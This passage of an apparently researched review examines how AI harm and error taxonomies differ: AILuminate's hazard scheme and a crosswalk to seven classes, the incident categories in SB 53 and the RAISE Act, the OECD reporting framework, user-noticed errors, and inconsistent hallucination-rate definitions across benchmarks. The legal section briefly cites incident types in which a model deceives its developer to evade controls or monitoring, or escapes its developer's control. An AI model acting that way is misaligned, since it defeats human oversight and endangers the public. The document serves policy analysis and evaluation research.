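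| AILuminate | Replies to test prompts | 12 hazards in 3 groups | Whether the reply breaks the rules |

Khan and Prithula designed the 66 types to be mutually exclusive, but some of them overlap. "Fraud, scams, or financial exploitation" is listed as a harm to individuals, and fraud appears again under harm to the economy. Political oppression also appears in two places. An injury from a wrong dose could be classed as bodily harm, health harm or "AI and automation harm", the last of which names a cause. Khan and Prithula tested the eleven categories by asking whether removing each one would leave some harms impossible to express. They found that it would in every case, which is a reason to keep all eleven but does not show that two annotators would put the same event in the same category.

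### What AILuminate counts

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and academic association. It tests chatbots with 12,000 confidential prompts, 1,000 for each of these hazards:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy.
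- Contextual hazards: sexual content and specialized advice, which may be harmless or even wanted in some products. A company can leave these out of its test.

Each hazard has a rule for which replies are acceptable. A model may describe violent crime, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. A character in a story may say things that the model may not say directly to the user. These rules let annotators apply the scheme without knowing anything about the person asking.

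The rule for specialized advice shows how much a hazard can differ from a harm. Annotators check whether a reply gives medical, legal, financial or electoral advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. The model that told the patient to take 10 mg would pass if it added "ask your doctor", while a model that gave the correct 5 mg without a disclaimer would fail. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards the benchmark ignores, and state that the taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

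The overall score also leaves out severity:

score = (replies that break the rules / all replies) × 100%

Suppose two models each break the rules on 120 of the 12,000 prompts, or 1%. One gives financial advice without a disclaimer and the other produces child sexual abuse material. They receive the same overall grade, although their grades for those two hazards would differ.

Even those separate grades are approximate, because the benchmark categorizes every bad reply by the hazard its prompt was meant to elicit. If a prompt meant to elicit defamation produces instructions for fraud, the reply counts against the model's defamation grade. Annotators decide only whether a reply breaks any rule, so their labels can't be used to correct the category. Ghosh and colleagues list identifying the actual hazard in each reply as a possible improvement.

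### Folding twelve hazards into seven

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, built small safety classifiers that run on ordinary computers. They started from AILuminate's taxonomy instead of inventing one, so that others could compare their results. But public data contained too few examples of some hazards to train a separate class for each, and other hazards looked alike to a classifier. They therefore merged the 12 hazards into seven classes and published a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. The last column here compares the two sets of definitions.

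| Class | AILuminate hazards | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons | Gains conventional weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate, defamation | Attacks on groups join false claims about one person |
| Sexual content | Sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, sexual content | Legal adult material joins serious crimes |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Little |
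| Sensitive information | Privacy, intellectual property | Gains leaks of confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialized advice | Gains other harm done through advice, loses elections |
| Illicit acts | Nonviolent crimes | Appears to lose illegal firearms to physical harm |

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues call the conversion "lossy but consistent". Each class always expands to the same list of hazards, but the class alone does not show which of them occurred. Suppose a model breaks AILuminate's rules on 6% of the 3,000 prompts for the three hazards in the sexual content class. Each hazard has 1,000 prompts, so

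(r₁ + r₂ + r₃) / 3 = 6%

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rates for sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation and sexual content. The three rates must add up to 18%, but nothing else about them is known. The model may have written legal pornography in reply to 18% of the prompts for sexual content and done nothing else wrong. It may equally have failed on 18% of the prompts about child sexual exploitation. A developer would respond very differently to those two results.

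The problem comes from moved boundaries as well as merged classes. AILuminate lists the illegal manufacture of firearms under nonviolent crimes, but the new physical harm class covers instructions for conventional weapons. The table maps nonviolent crimes only to illicit acts, so a question about making a gun would fall under physical harm instead of the class the table predicts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues describe harmful advice as a superset of AILuminate's specialized advice, but they exclude elections, which specialized advice includes.

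The unit of annotation changed too. AILuminate scores replies, while da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained their classifiers on prompts. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the model refuses, the prompt belongs under physical harm but the reply breaks no rule. Even the self-harm class, which corresponds to a single hazard, therefore can't be converted into an AILuminate score.

There were practical reasons for most of this loss, and publishing the crosswalk let readers find it. The merger would lose less if each example kept any original hazard label it had.

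Keeping all 12 names does not guarantee the same categories either. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a test of Arabic language models, adopts every AILuminate hazard but rewords the definitions. One of its definitions covers replies "related to" sexual assault, whereas AILuminate allows a model to give information about sex crimes as long as it doesn't enable or encourage them. Read literally, the new wording would cover a reply explaining how to report an assault.

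### What developers must report

Lawmakers create categories of their own when they decide which events a company must report. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing power used to train them. AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
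- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Only the first three kinds of incident require harm, because the fourth concerns behaviour.

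New York began with a different definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, also covered the theft of weights, the failure of important controls and some autonomous behaviour when these were evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Legislators then replaced that text with the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repeats California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

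Perset and colleagues' framework for the OECD has a much wider scope. Governments can build reporting systems on its 29 questions, but it is not a law. The seven mandatory questions cover a title, a description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, the AI system's connection to the event, the type of harm and its severity.

Three hypothetical events show the effects of these differences. The answers rest on an ordinary reading of the texts, since no court has ruled on such cases here.

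| Event | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | RAISE Act as first passed | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong dose kills one patient | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Incident |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable as a theft | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow |
| A model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Hazard, if harm could plausibly follow |

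Neither state law covers the death of a patient after a chatbot's wrong answer, because both laws address catastrophes and a wrong answer doesn't mean that anyone has lost control of the chatbot. That choice is defensible for a law about frontier models, but it means that official counts of critical safety incidents will be of little use for measuring everyday injuries.

New York's change of text made its categories comparable with California's but eliminated some early warnings. Reports from the two states may still differ, because California gives developers 15 days after they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's 72-hour period can also start when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so its reports may include more suspected incidents that turn out to be something else. Both states require disclosure within 24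 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The OECD framework's question about severity uses a single scale to record both whether harm occurred and how bad it was or could have been. The options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. If someone read these as a ranking, a model that nearly caused a plane crash would rank below one that caused a minor injury. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats the type of incident and how far a risk has materialized as separate choices in designing a reporting system. Recording severity separately as well would make the OECD's answers easier to compare.

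### Setting priorities and assigning responsibility

Harm labels help people decide which errors to deal with first, something that labels for output or mechanism can't do alone. Harm labels also suit law, because legal duties and claims for compensation often depend on whether someone was injured or lost money, and an insurer learns little about a claim from a label like "contradicts the source".

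Sorting by harm can also reveal dangers that developers overlook. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with 869 recorded incidents and found that malicious use accounted for over 22% of the incidents but only 4% of the risks developers mentioned. Most of the malicious use was fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. A developer who reads only about model errors might miss these harms, since a model that produces a convincing fake video may be working as designed.

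Incident counts, however, are a poor guide to slower harms. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the risks in the MIT Repository but 4% of the recorded incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms take longer to appear and attract less news coverage. The MIT tracker leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs, because it rates incidents one at a time. A government that set its priorities by these counts would probably focus on sudden, newsworthy events.

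A harm label also doesn't show what needs fixing. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* describes six mechanisms behind recorded incidents, including deliberate misuse, cyberattacks and failures of the AI itself. Two people may lose the same amount of money, one because a scammer used a chatbot and the other because a chatbot miscalculated a tax bill. The type of harm is the same, but a filter against scams would help only the first person. Some proposed schemes therefore record the cause, the behaviour and the harm together.

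### When the same sentence is harmless or deadly

A more basic objection is that harm comes from how a reader uses the output rather than from the output itself. A wrong dose that could kill a patient would be no danger to a novelist who wanted it for a story. Two annotators who imagine different readers can therefore label the same sentence differently without either making a mistake.

Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by judging content under fixed rules and letting companies switch off the contextual hazards. This makes their labels easier to repeat, but the labels describe what a reply might enable, not what it did. Khan and Prithula record the victim and the circumstances separately, which describes an event more accurately but requires information that someone testing a chatbot doesn't have. Hazard labels are therefore the better choice before release, and harm labels are better afterwards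 if the facts of the event are known.

Often nobody knows whether an error caused harm. In CSET's first coding of 100 incidents, published by the AI Incident Database, annotators recorded harm in 41 cases and a near-miss in 15, and could not tell in the other 44. Someone had noticed and reported all of these incidents, so the share of unclear cases is probably higher among unreported mistakes. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that without reporting laws, companies have little incentive to disclose harms that could expose them to lawsuits or damage their reputation.

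Missing information can also make an incident look harmless. The MIT tracker's lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. An incident could therefore get the same rating whether a doctor confirmed that the patient was well or no reporter asked. An "unknown" option, like the one in CSET's first coding, would distinguish the two cases.

Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as distress or lost trust. Other people can verify a broken arm after the event. If a child watches a violent video, an observer may see the child cry but can't directly see the psychological harm, and there may be harm even if the child doesn't cry. Separating the two lets organisations share data on the harms they can agree about. Intangible harm still matters, and a count limited to tangible harm would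 miss much of the harm to people who use chatbots for company or advice.

Some cases involve both tangible and intangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase describe a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud that wrongly accused thousands of families, disproportionately immigrant families. The families lost benefits and fell into debt, tangible harms that investigators could add up. The discrimination was also a large part of what was wrong, but it is harder to quantify.

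### Whose idea of harm

Countries and communities also disagree about what counts as harm. Hoffmann and Frase note that definitions often depend on local laws and social norms, and give this as a reason efforts to track AI harm fragment. Two large incident collections show steep growth, but their totals differ substantially, probably because each defines and collects incidents differently.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate's guidelines follow US cultural norms. Its developers held no public comment period. Translating the prompts only partly solves this. Abdelnasser and colleagues point out that Arabic speakers may refer to mental health, religion or honour indirectly, so a filter trained on translated English can miss a harmful request or block an innocent one.

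Khan and Prithula argue that a taxonomy can remain valid across cultures if different moral theories support it. They rated their eleven categories under eleven ethical theories, from utilitarianism to natural law, and found at least moderate support for every category. But they rated broad headings such as "reputational or identity harm", which few people would reject. Countries that agree that ruining someone's reputation is harmful may still disagree about whether a true statement can be defamatory, or whether the dead have reputations that the law should protect. AILuminate's rule forbids damaging falsehoods about the living and allows them about people who died at least 25 years ago, but it is unclear how the rule applies to someone who died last year.

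Countries that disagree about such cases can still share categories. They can use the same name for a type of harm and publish different rules for what falls under it, much as the OECD framework lets governments report in a common format while following their own laws. Their totals would still differ, but readers could see which rule caused the difference. The rules should rarely need to differ for deaths, broken bones and lost money.

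## Sorting by what users notice

Researchers in human-computer interaction treat the user's response as part of the error, so they distinguish a wrong dose that a pharmacist questions from one that a patient doesn't. They sort errors by whether the conversation broke down, whether users got what they wanted, how much work it took to fix the problem, and whether users trusted an answer they should have doubted.

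Taxonomies that sort errors by what users notice get most of their evidence from users, and this evidence differs from annotators' labels in two ways. Users complain about replies that contain no false statements, and they overlook false statements that anyone could catch by looking them up.

### What scientists noticed in answers about their own papers

Few people can judge an answer about a scientific paper better than its author. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from such judgements. Two scientists asked a question-answering system 68 questions about their own papers and commented on each reply. They and a language-processing specialist then coded the comments. Of the 49 resulting codes, 20 came from both the scientists and the specialist, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the specialist.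 The team merged them into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

The scientists had also called some replies "misleading". The team dropped that code because misleading the reader is a consequence of many kinds of error. This made the taxonomy focus more on the text itself and less on how it affects readers.

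Ten other scientists, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center, then each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first said aloud what was wrong with the replies, without having seen the taxonomy, and then worked through a checklist based on it. The table shows how many scientists identified some of the errors at each stage.

| Error | Unprompted | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
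| Misinterprets the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Misinterprets the question | 8 | 1 |
| Needless length | 8 | 0 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The zeros probably mean that the checklist had little left to add. Invented citations are the exception. One scientist noticed a bad citation because it got the scientist's own name wrong, but hardly anyone checked the references before reaching the checklist's question about them. The count of eight is uncertain because the paper's text names only five scientists who found such errors with the checklist, but five is still far more than one.

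The sessions lasted two hours and the system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, so the counts are weak evidence of how often current systems invent citations. The finding about what people check is more likely to hold, because a made-up reference from a better model would look at least as convincing.

The scientists also disagreed with one another. Some wanted full technical detail, while others called the same level of detail verbose. Some admired the system for admitting it lacked information, while others found this frustrating. Annotation teams normally try to remove such disagreement with a boundary rule, but here both sides may be describing their own needs accurately.

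### One reply, read two ways

One scientist asked how diffractive optics, components that use fine patterns to bend light, are made. The reply described their properties and uses. The scientist said that nothing in the reply was wrong, but it didn't answer the question.

Suppose the same reply had also run to six paragraphs, presented a tentative finding as settled, and ended by citing a plausible paper that doesn't exist. An annotator who checks each claim against the sources would probably report different errors than the scientist who asked the question.

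| Part of the reply | Annotator checking claims | Scientist who asked |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that answer another question | No error | The question is unanswered |
| Six paragraphs | No error | Too long |
| Tentative finding stated as settled | No error, if the codebook ignores how firmly a claim is made | Overconfident, if the scientist knows the finding |
| Reference to a nonexistent paper | Fabricated | Probably nothing |

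A broader codebook would close much of this gap. Huang and colleagues already have a category for ignored instructions, and an output-based scheme could also include length. But the annotator would still have to know what the scientist wanted, which may not be clear from the question alone. *MonitrLLM* (2026) sorted failures in 194 conversations that users had submitted with notes on the outcome, and found that most were clear only from the transcript and the note together.

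The same study shows how an unnoticed error can distort users' ratings. Of the 45 conversations with failures, 15 involved a misread request and seven a factual error. Users' average satisfaction rating was 2.80 for the misread requests and 3.57 for the factual errors, probably because they had only partly detected the latter. Seven conversations are too few for a firm comparison, but a developer who fixed the lowest-rated failures first would leave the factual errors until later.

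### Perceived reliability and actual error

Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, measure what users believe about a system's reliability with a questionnaire. It covers five dimensions: factual accuracy, sources, logical coherence, deceptive presentation, and whether the system accepts correction. Each has one favourable and one unfavourable statement, which users rate from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree):

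dimension score = (favourable rating − unfavourable rating) / 4

The overall score is the average of the five scores and runs from −1 to 1. A user who agrees (+1) that the response was factually reliable and disagrees (−1) that the model often made things up gives an accuracy score of 0.5.

In the trial, 193 people with no professional experience of AI development each tried two of five commercial chatbots. They wrote at least three prompts on subjects they could check and at least three traps, such as questions about invented people. Factual accuracy scored highest, at 0.34, while sources scored 0.18 and deceptive presentation 0.09. Users agreed in 44% of the evaluations that the chatbot had presented false information confidently and misleadingly, but in only 23% that it frequently produced false information.

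Müller and colleagues conclude that users saw presentation and traceability, rather than accuracy, as the main weakness. The wording of the statements may partly explain this result. The two statements on deception, "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize" and "The LLM presented false information in a confident and misleading manner", aren't opposites. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking about a fictional chemist and receives a confident biography could reasonably agree with both, which gives a score of 0. The statement on missing sources also covers invented ones, so the score doesn't distinguish a chatbot that cites nothing from one that makes up its citations.

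Cohen's kappa can't be used here, because a second person cannot report the first person's impression. Müller and colleagues instead report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to the ten statements move together. The alpha of 0.87 is good evidence that the statements have something in common, but it doesn't show that users' impressions follow the chatbots' real error rates, which nobody measured. They acknowledge this and propose testing how well the scores correlate with factual precision. If the correlation is below 0.20, they say, the scale needs a new name or structure.

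In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared users' impressions with known errors. They showed 599 people 18 questions each, answered with a mix of correct answers, deliberately false ones and, for most participants, refusals. On a five-point scale, participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. Yet they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, and rated their satisfaction with unexplained refusals at only about 1.2 out of 5.

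A taxonomy that ranked errors by dissatisfaction would therefore treat a justified refusal as a worse error than a falsehood. The participants had nothing at stake, and a patient asking about a dose might prefer the refusal. But the experiment shows that "how accurate was this?" and "how satisfied are you?" are separate questions, so a user-based taxonomy needs to specify which one users answered.

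The results also depend on whether users rate individual responses or the whole system. Participants disliked individual refusals, but the groups that had seen refusals did not rate the system significantly differently at the end from the group that had not. If researchers had asked only at the end, they might have concluded that users did not mind refusals.

### From broken conversations to repair

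Researchers were sorting errors by their effect on a conversation before ChatGPT. In *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems*, Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues (2021) studied replies that caused a breakdown in casual conversations with Japanese chatbots. One earlier taxonomy was based on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of cooperative conversation, such as being relevant and giving the right amount of information, but it suited conversation between people better than conversation with a faulty machine. Another grouped more than 1,500 comments that researchers wrote about chatbot errors, but it depended on the chatbots of its day.

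Higashinaka and colleagues combined the two taxonomies, one derived from Grice and the other from comments, into 17 error types. The types are classified by where the problem lies (a single utterance, the response to the user, the wider conversation or social norms) and by whether it concerns form or content. If a user asks "Do you have favorite sweets?" and the chatbot answers only "Yes", the form is right but the chatbot ignores what the user expected. On 599 faulty replies, agreement between two experts, measured by kappa, was 0.57 with the new taxonomy, compared with 0.19 for the Grice-based one and 0.36 for the comment-based one.

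However, these breakdowns reflect how the conversations looked to outsiders. Thirty annotators who had not taken part in the conversations read each reply, and the team selected the replies that at least half had marked as a breakdown or possible breakdown. The taxonomy is still in use. *ChatChecker* (2025) included it in a language model's prompt, and the model detected breakdowns better than an earlier method but had particular trouble naming the type of error.

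In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 107 people look through their recent ChatGPT conversations, mark the replies that had dissatisfied them, and choose the reasons from seven categories. After filtering, the data covered 377 GPT-3.5 replies marked by 94 people. Failure to understand the user's intent made up 32% of the reasons chosen and inaccuracy only 16%, but inaccuracy had the highest average severity, at 6.5 out of 10 compared with 5.6 for intent.

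The seven categories came from a review of 59 papers, so users were sorting their experiences into categories that researchers had defined. The reasons users gave also varied with their self-rated knowledge of language models. Inaccuracy accounted for 17% of the reasons given by people who rated their knowledge as high and 12% of those given by people who rated it as low. The first group may have received more wrong answers, or it may have been better at spotting them.

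Kim, Lee and colleagues also recorded how users tried to fix the problems. Users most often restated what they wanted in more detail, which worked better than pointing out the mistake or repeating the prompt. About a third of the time they did nothing. The study reports that 72% of dissatisfaction stayed unresolved, though its figures for how often users tried something (66%) and how often that worked (58%) imply about 62%. Most problems remained unresolved by either figure.

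Repair effort is useful to record because the final answer doesn't show how many attempts it took. A user may get the right dose only on the fifth attempt, after four failures. But a complaint doesn't prove that the model was wrong. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), a study of students using ChatGPT, one message reads "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". The message expresses frustration, which in that study was among the strongest signs that a student would stop using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who had the right answer.

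Chat logs are a poor substitute for asking users whether they were satisfied. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) used the data from Kim, Lee and colleagues to test whether a model could identify dissatisfied users from the text. On their measure, random guessing would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% when given only the chatbot's reply and 25.9% when given only the user's next message. Small models trained for the task reached about 33%, which is still modest. This method also cannot detect people who left without writing anything more.

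The method may also change which errors seem most common. *WildFeedback* (2024) inferred users' dissatisfaction from their conversations instead of asking them, and found that it was often about facts. People who spot a false statement tend to say so, as Kim, Lee and colleagues found, but someone whose intent the model missed may just rephrase the request.

### A fourth basis or a way to observe the other three

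Müller and colleagues argue that existing taxonomies classify text by its relation to a reference and leave out its relation to the reader. A falsehood that a user notices and discounts gets the same label as one that the user acts on. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sorts failures by this difference. A failure is visible if the user noticed and reacted, invisible if the user did not catch it or react, and mixed if the user caught some problems and missed others. These labels can't be worked out from the other three bases, because two patients may receive the same wrong dose, with the same cause and possible harm, and only one may notice and phone the pharmacist.

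There is also a good case against treating what users notice as a fourth basis. Calling a failure invisible requires first establishing that something went wrong, and the user's opinion can't help with that. Most categories in the expert schema describe the text, even though they came from its readers. The exception is system failures, which concern causes. Martin-Boyle and colleagues left these out of the checklist because identifying them requires knowledge of language models that the scientists might not have. Most of the practitioners Narayanan Venkit and colleagues surveyed also described hallucination in terms of accuracy or faithfulness. On this view, users help detect failures, and they are good at noticing missed intent but poor at catching invented references.

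Users who try to sort by cause run into the same limit. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification* (Beyer, 2026) describes 22 patterns noticed during more than 660 hours of work with Anthropic's Claude, mostly on legal research. Six are types of hallucination, including one in which the model fills a gap in its knowledge and another in which it brings in the wrong associations from training. In both cases, a user sees only a false statement. Beyer often asked Claude what type of mistake it had made, but one of the 22 patterns is that a model's explanations of its own mistakes are usually rationalizations. Because the taxonomy is one person's account, it is stronger evidence that users want a vocabulary for errors than that this vocabulary is right.

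The second view fits most of the published user-based categories. An output-based scheme can include unanswered questions and needlessly long replies, as long as annotators know what the user wanted. The first view is right about a smaller group of facts: whether the user noticed the error, what it took to repair it, and whether the user relied on it. These facts concern what happened between a person and a system, so annotators can't establish them by checking the text.

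They are also hard to collect. The definition of an invisible failure covers both users who noticed nothing and users who noticed but kept quiet. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' data, a third of the dissatisfaction led to no attempt at repair. Asking users directly separates the two groups but also prompts them to look for mistakes, as the checklist did with the invented citations. It is safer to ask after the user has acted on the reply, or to observe the action itself, such as whether a participant in a simulated consultation writes down 10 mg or goes back to the leaflet.

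## What fragmentation has cost benchmark comparisons

A hallucination rate is a fraction, and benchmarks disagree about both halves of it. Suppose someone asks a model 100 factual questions. It gets 60 right and declines to answer 15. It gets the other 25 wrong, hedging on 10 of them and sounding confident on 15. This one set of replies supports at least five rates:

| What counts as hallucination | Calculation | Rate |
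|---|---|---|
| Any reply that is not correct | (15 + 10 + 15) / 100 | 40% |
| Any wrong answer | (10 + 15) / 100 | 25% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 25 / 85 | 29.4% |
| Confident wrong answers only | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of replies that are not correct | 25 / 40 | 62.5% |

Identical replies from two models could produce error rates of 15% and 62.5%, and a buyer who saw those figures would probably conclude that the second model invents facts about four times as often.

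Researchers use all five definitions, or something very close to them. *HalluWorld* calculates its hallucination rate as 100% minus accuracy, so a model that says it lacks the evidence to answer a question it could have answered would count as hallucinating. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test of safety, security and privacy, divides wrong answers by all answers and does not count refusals as hallucinations. Its designers considered a stricter measure that penalises abstention, but kept the milder one. The company Vectara's leaderboard for summaries calculates the rate only on the articles a model agreed to summarise. Many of the papers that Kim and colleagues audited count only confident errors, which leaves out the hedged answers that many detectors flag most readily. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual recall, divides wrong answers by all replies that are not correct,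 including partial answers and refusals.

Each definition measures something useful. A patient might want to know how often a reply will be wrong, while Artificial Analysis measures what a model does when it doesn't have the right answer. But the definitions respond differently when the model improves. For example, the developer could train the model to decline the ten questions on which it had hedged, or teach it ten facts so that it correctly answers ten questions it used to decline.

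| Rate | Original model | Declines the ten hedged questions | Learns ten new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not correct | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Wrong | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Wrong among attempted | 29.4% | 20% | 26.3% |
| Confidently wrong | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong among not correct | 62.5% | 37.5% | 83.3% |

The model that learned ten facts is more useful and gives no more false answers than before. Yet its hallucination rate under the Artificial Analysis definition rises by about 21 points, because the 25 wrong answers are now a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. A developer who tracked only that rate would think the training had made the model worse.

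### When the ranking turns over

Real models swap ranks in the same way. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reports accuracy and hallucination rates for three well-known models, from which the other rates can be calculated. GPT-5, for example, answered 39% of the questions correctly, and 81% of its remaining replies were wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to 0.81 × 61%, or about 49%, of all questions.

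| Model | Wrong among not correct | Wrong | Not correct | Wrong among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 26% | 22% | 84% | 58% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 39% | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 81% | 49% | 61% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models under two definitions and the highest under the other two. It answered far fewer questions correctly than the other models and usually declined rather than give a wrong answer, but its attempted answers were wrong more often than right. The last column ignores partial answers. Including them could reverse the small gap between Haiku and GPT-5 there, but is less likely to explain why Haiku does worse than Grok 4.

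The pattern persists in the newest models. On version 1.1 of the benchmark, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting leads on both accuracy, with 79%, and the net score, with 67. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. If it is the correct share minus the incorrect share, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined or partly answered about 9%. Its hallucination rate would then be 12/21, or roughly 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 therefore suits someone who wants the most correct answers, while Carbon suits someone who mainly wants to avoid false ones. Fable 5.2's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, also ranked first on accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold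 Mythos!*.

Very small models can also have low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, comes third with 8%. Earlier results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page put MiniCPM5-1B first, with 1%. Here too, a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis publishes accuracy next to the hallucination rate, which guards against misreading a low rate, but a news story or a sales page may report only one of the two.

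Even between one company's successive models, the definition of hallucination can determine which has the lower rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore lower than Mythos 5's if abstentions count along with wrong answers, but higher if only wrong answers count.

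### The same models on different benchmarks

Comparing separate benchmarks is harder because the questions and graders change along with the definition. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, helps because one laboratory there tested 37 Chinese and American models for both factual and faithfulness hallucinations, a split much like the one Huang and colleagues use. Higher scores are better on both, and the final score is their average.

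In HKU's published results for the leading 17 models, OpenAI's o3 scored 49 on facts (joint twelfth) and 100 on faithfulness (joint first), while Grok 4 scored 71 on facts (third) and 80 on faithfulness (joint twelfth). Averaging these nearly opposite results gave o3 a final score of 75 and Grok 4 a final score of 76, so a reader who saw only the final scores would think the two models were about equal.

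The faithfulness scores need to be read with some caution because the test may have been small. All 17 scores are multiples of four, as they would be on a test of 25 items. On a test of that size, the 20-point gap between o3 and Grok 4 would be a difference of five items.

GPT-5 and Grok 4 also change order between benchmarks. HKU ranks GPT-5 in its thinking mode first overall, with 86, and Grok 4 fifth. On the original *AA-Omniscience*, Grok 4 has a much lower hallucination rate, 64% against GPT-5's 81%. The two models may know about the same amount by either measure, since their accuracy was equal on *AA-Omniscience* and their factual scores from HKU differ by a single point. A plausible explanation is that GPT-5 leads in HKU's ranking because of the added faithfulness test and trails on *AA-Omniscience* because it guesses more. This is uncertain because the settings may not have matched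 exactly.

Another comparison is possible with FaithJudge, a Vectara project in which a language model checks whether outputs are faithful to their source. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives rates for four models that HKU also tested:

| Model | FaithJudge hallucination rate (lower is better) | HKU faithfulness (higher is better) | HKU factual score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
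| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% | 84 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% | 84 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% | 80 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 15.85% | 80 | 53 |

The Gemini models lead on both tests of faithfulness, although HKU's was in Chinese. On facts, GPT-4.1 moves to first and Gemini 2.5 Flash drops from first to last. This evidence is weak, because it covers only four models and a single test item may separate 84 from 80, but it suggests that the choice of reference can affect a ranking more than who runs the test.

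Claims of progress have the same weakness as rankings. Liu and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. The news site AIgazine, for example, put the improvement in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at roughly 30 to 40 percent. The share of incorrect claims fell from 1.5% in GPT-5.1 to 0.8%, a reduction of 47%, while the share of replies with at least one major error fell from 8.8% to 5.8%, a reduction of 34%. Measured against the original GPT-5, which had done better than GPT-5.1, the reductions were 27% for claims and 21% for replies. The improvement therefore ranges from 21% to 47%, depending on the unit and the earlier model used for comparison.

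### Nine datasets in one benchmark

The best-documented attempt to combine incompatible error data involves older models that summarise news. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal et al., 2022) merged nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact. In each dataset, people had judged whether machine-written summaries were consistent with the articles. All the articles came from two collections, CNN/DM and XSum.

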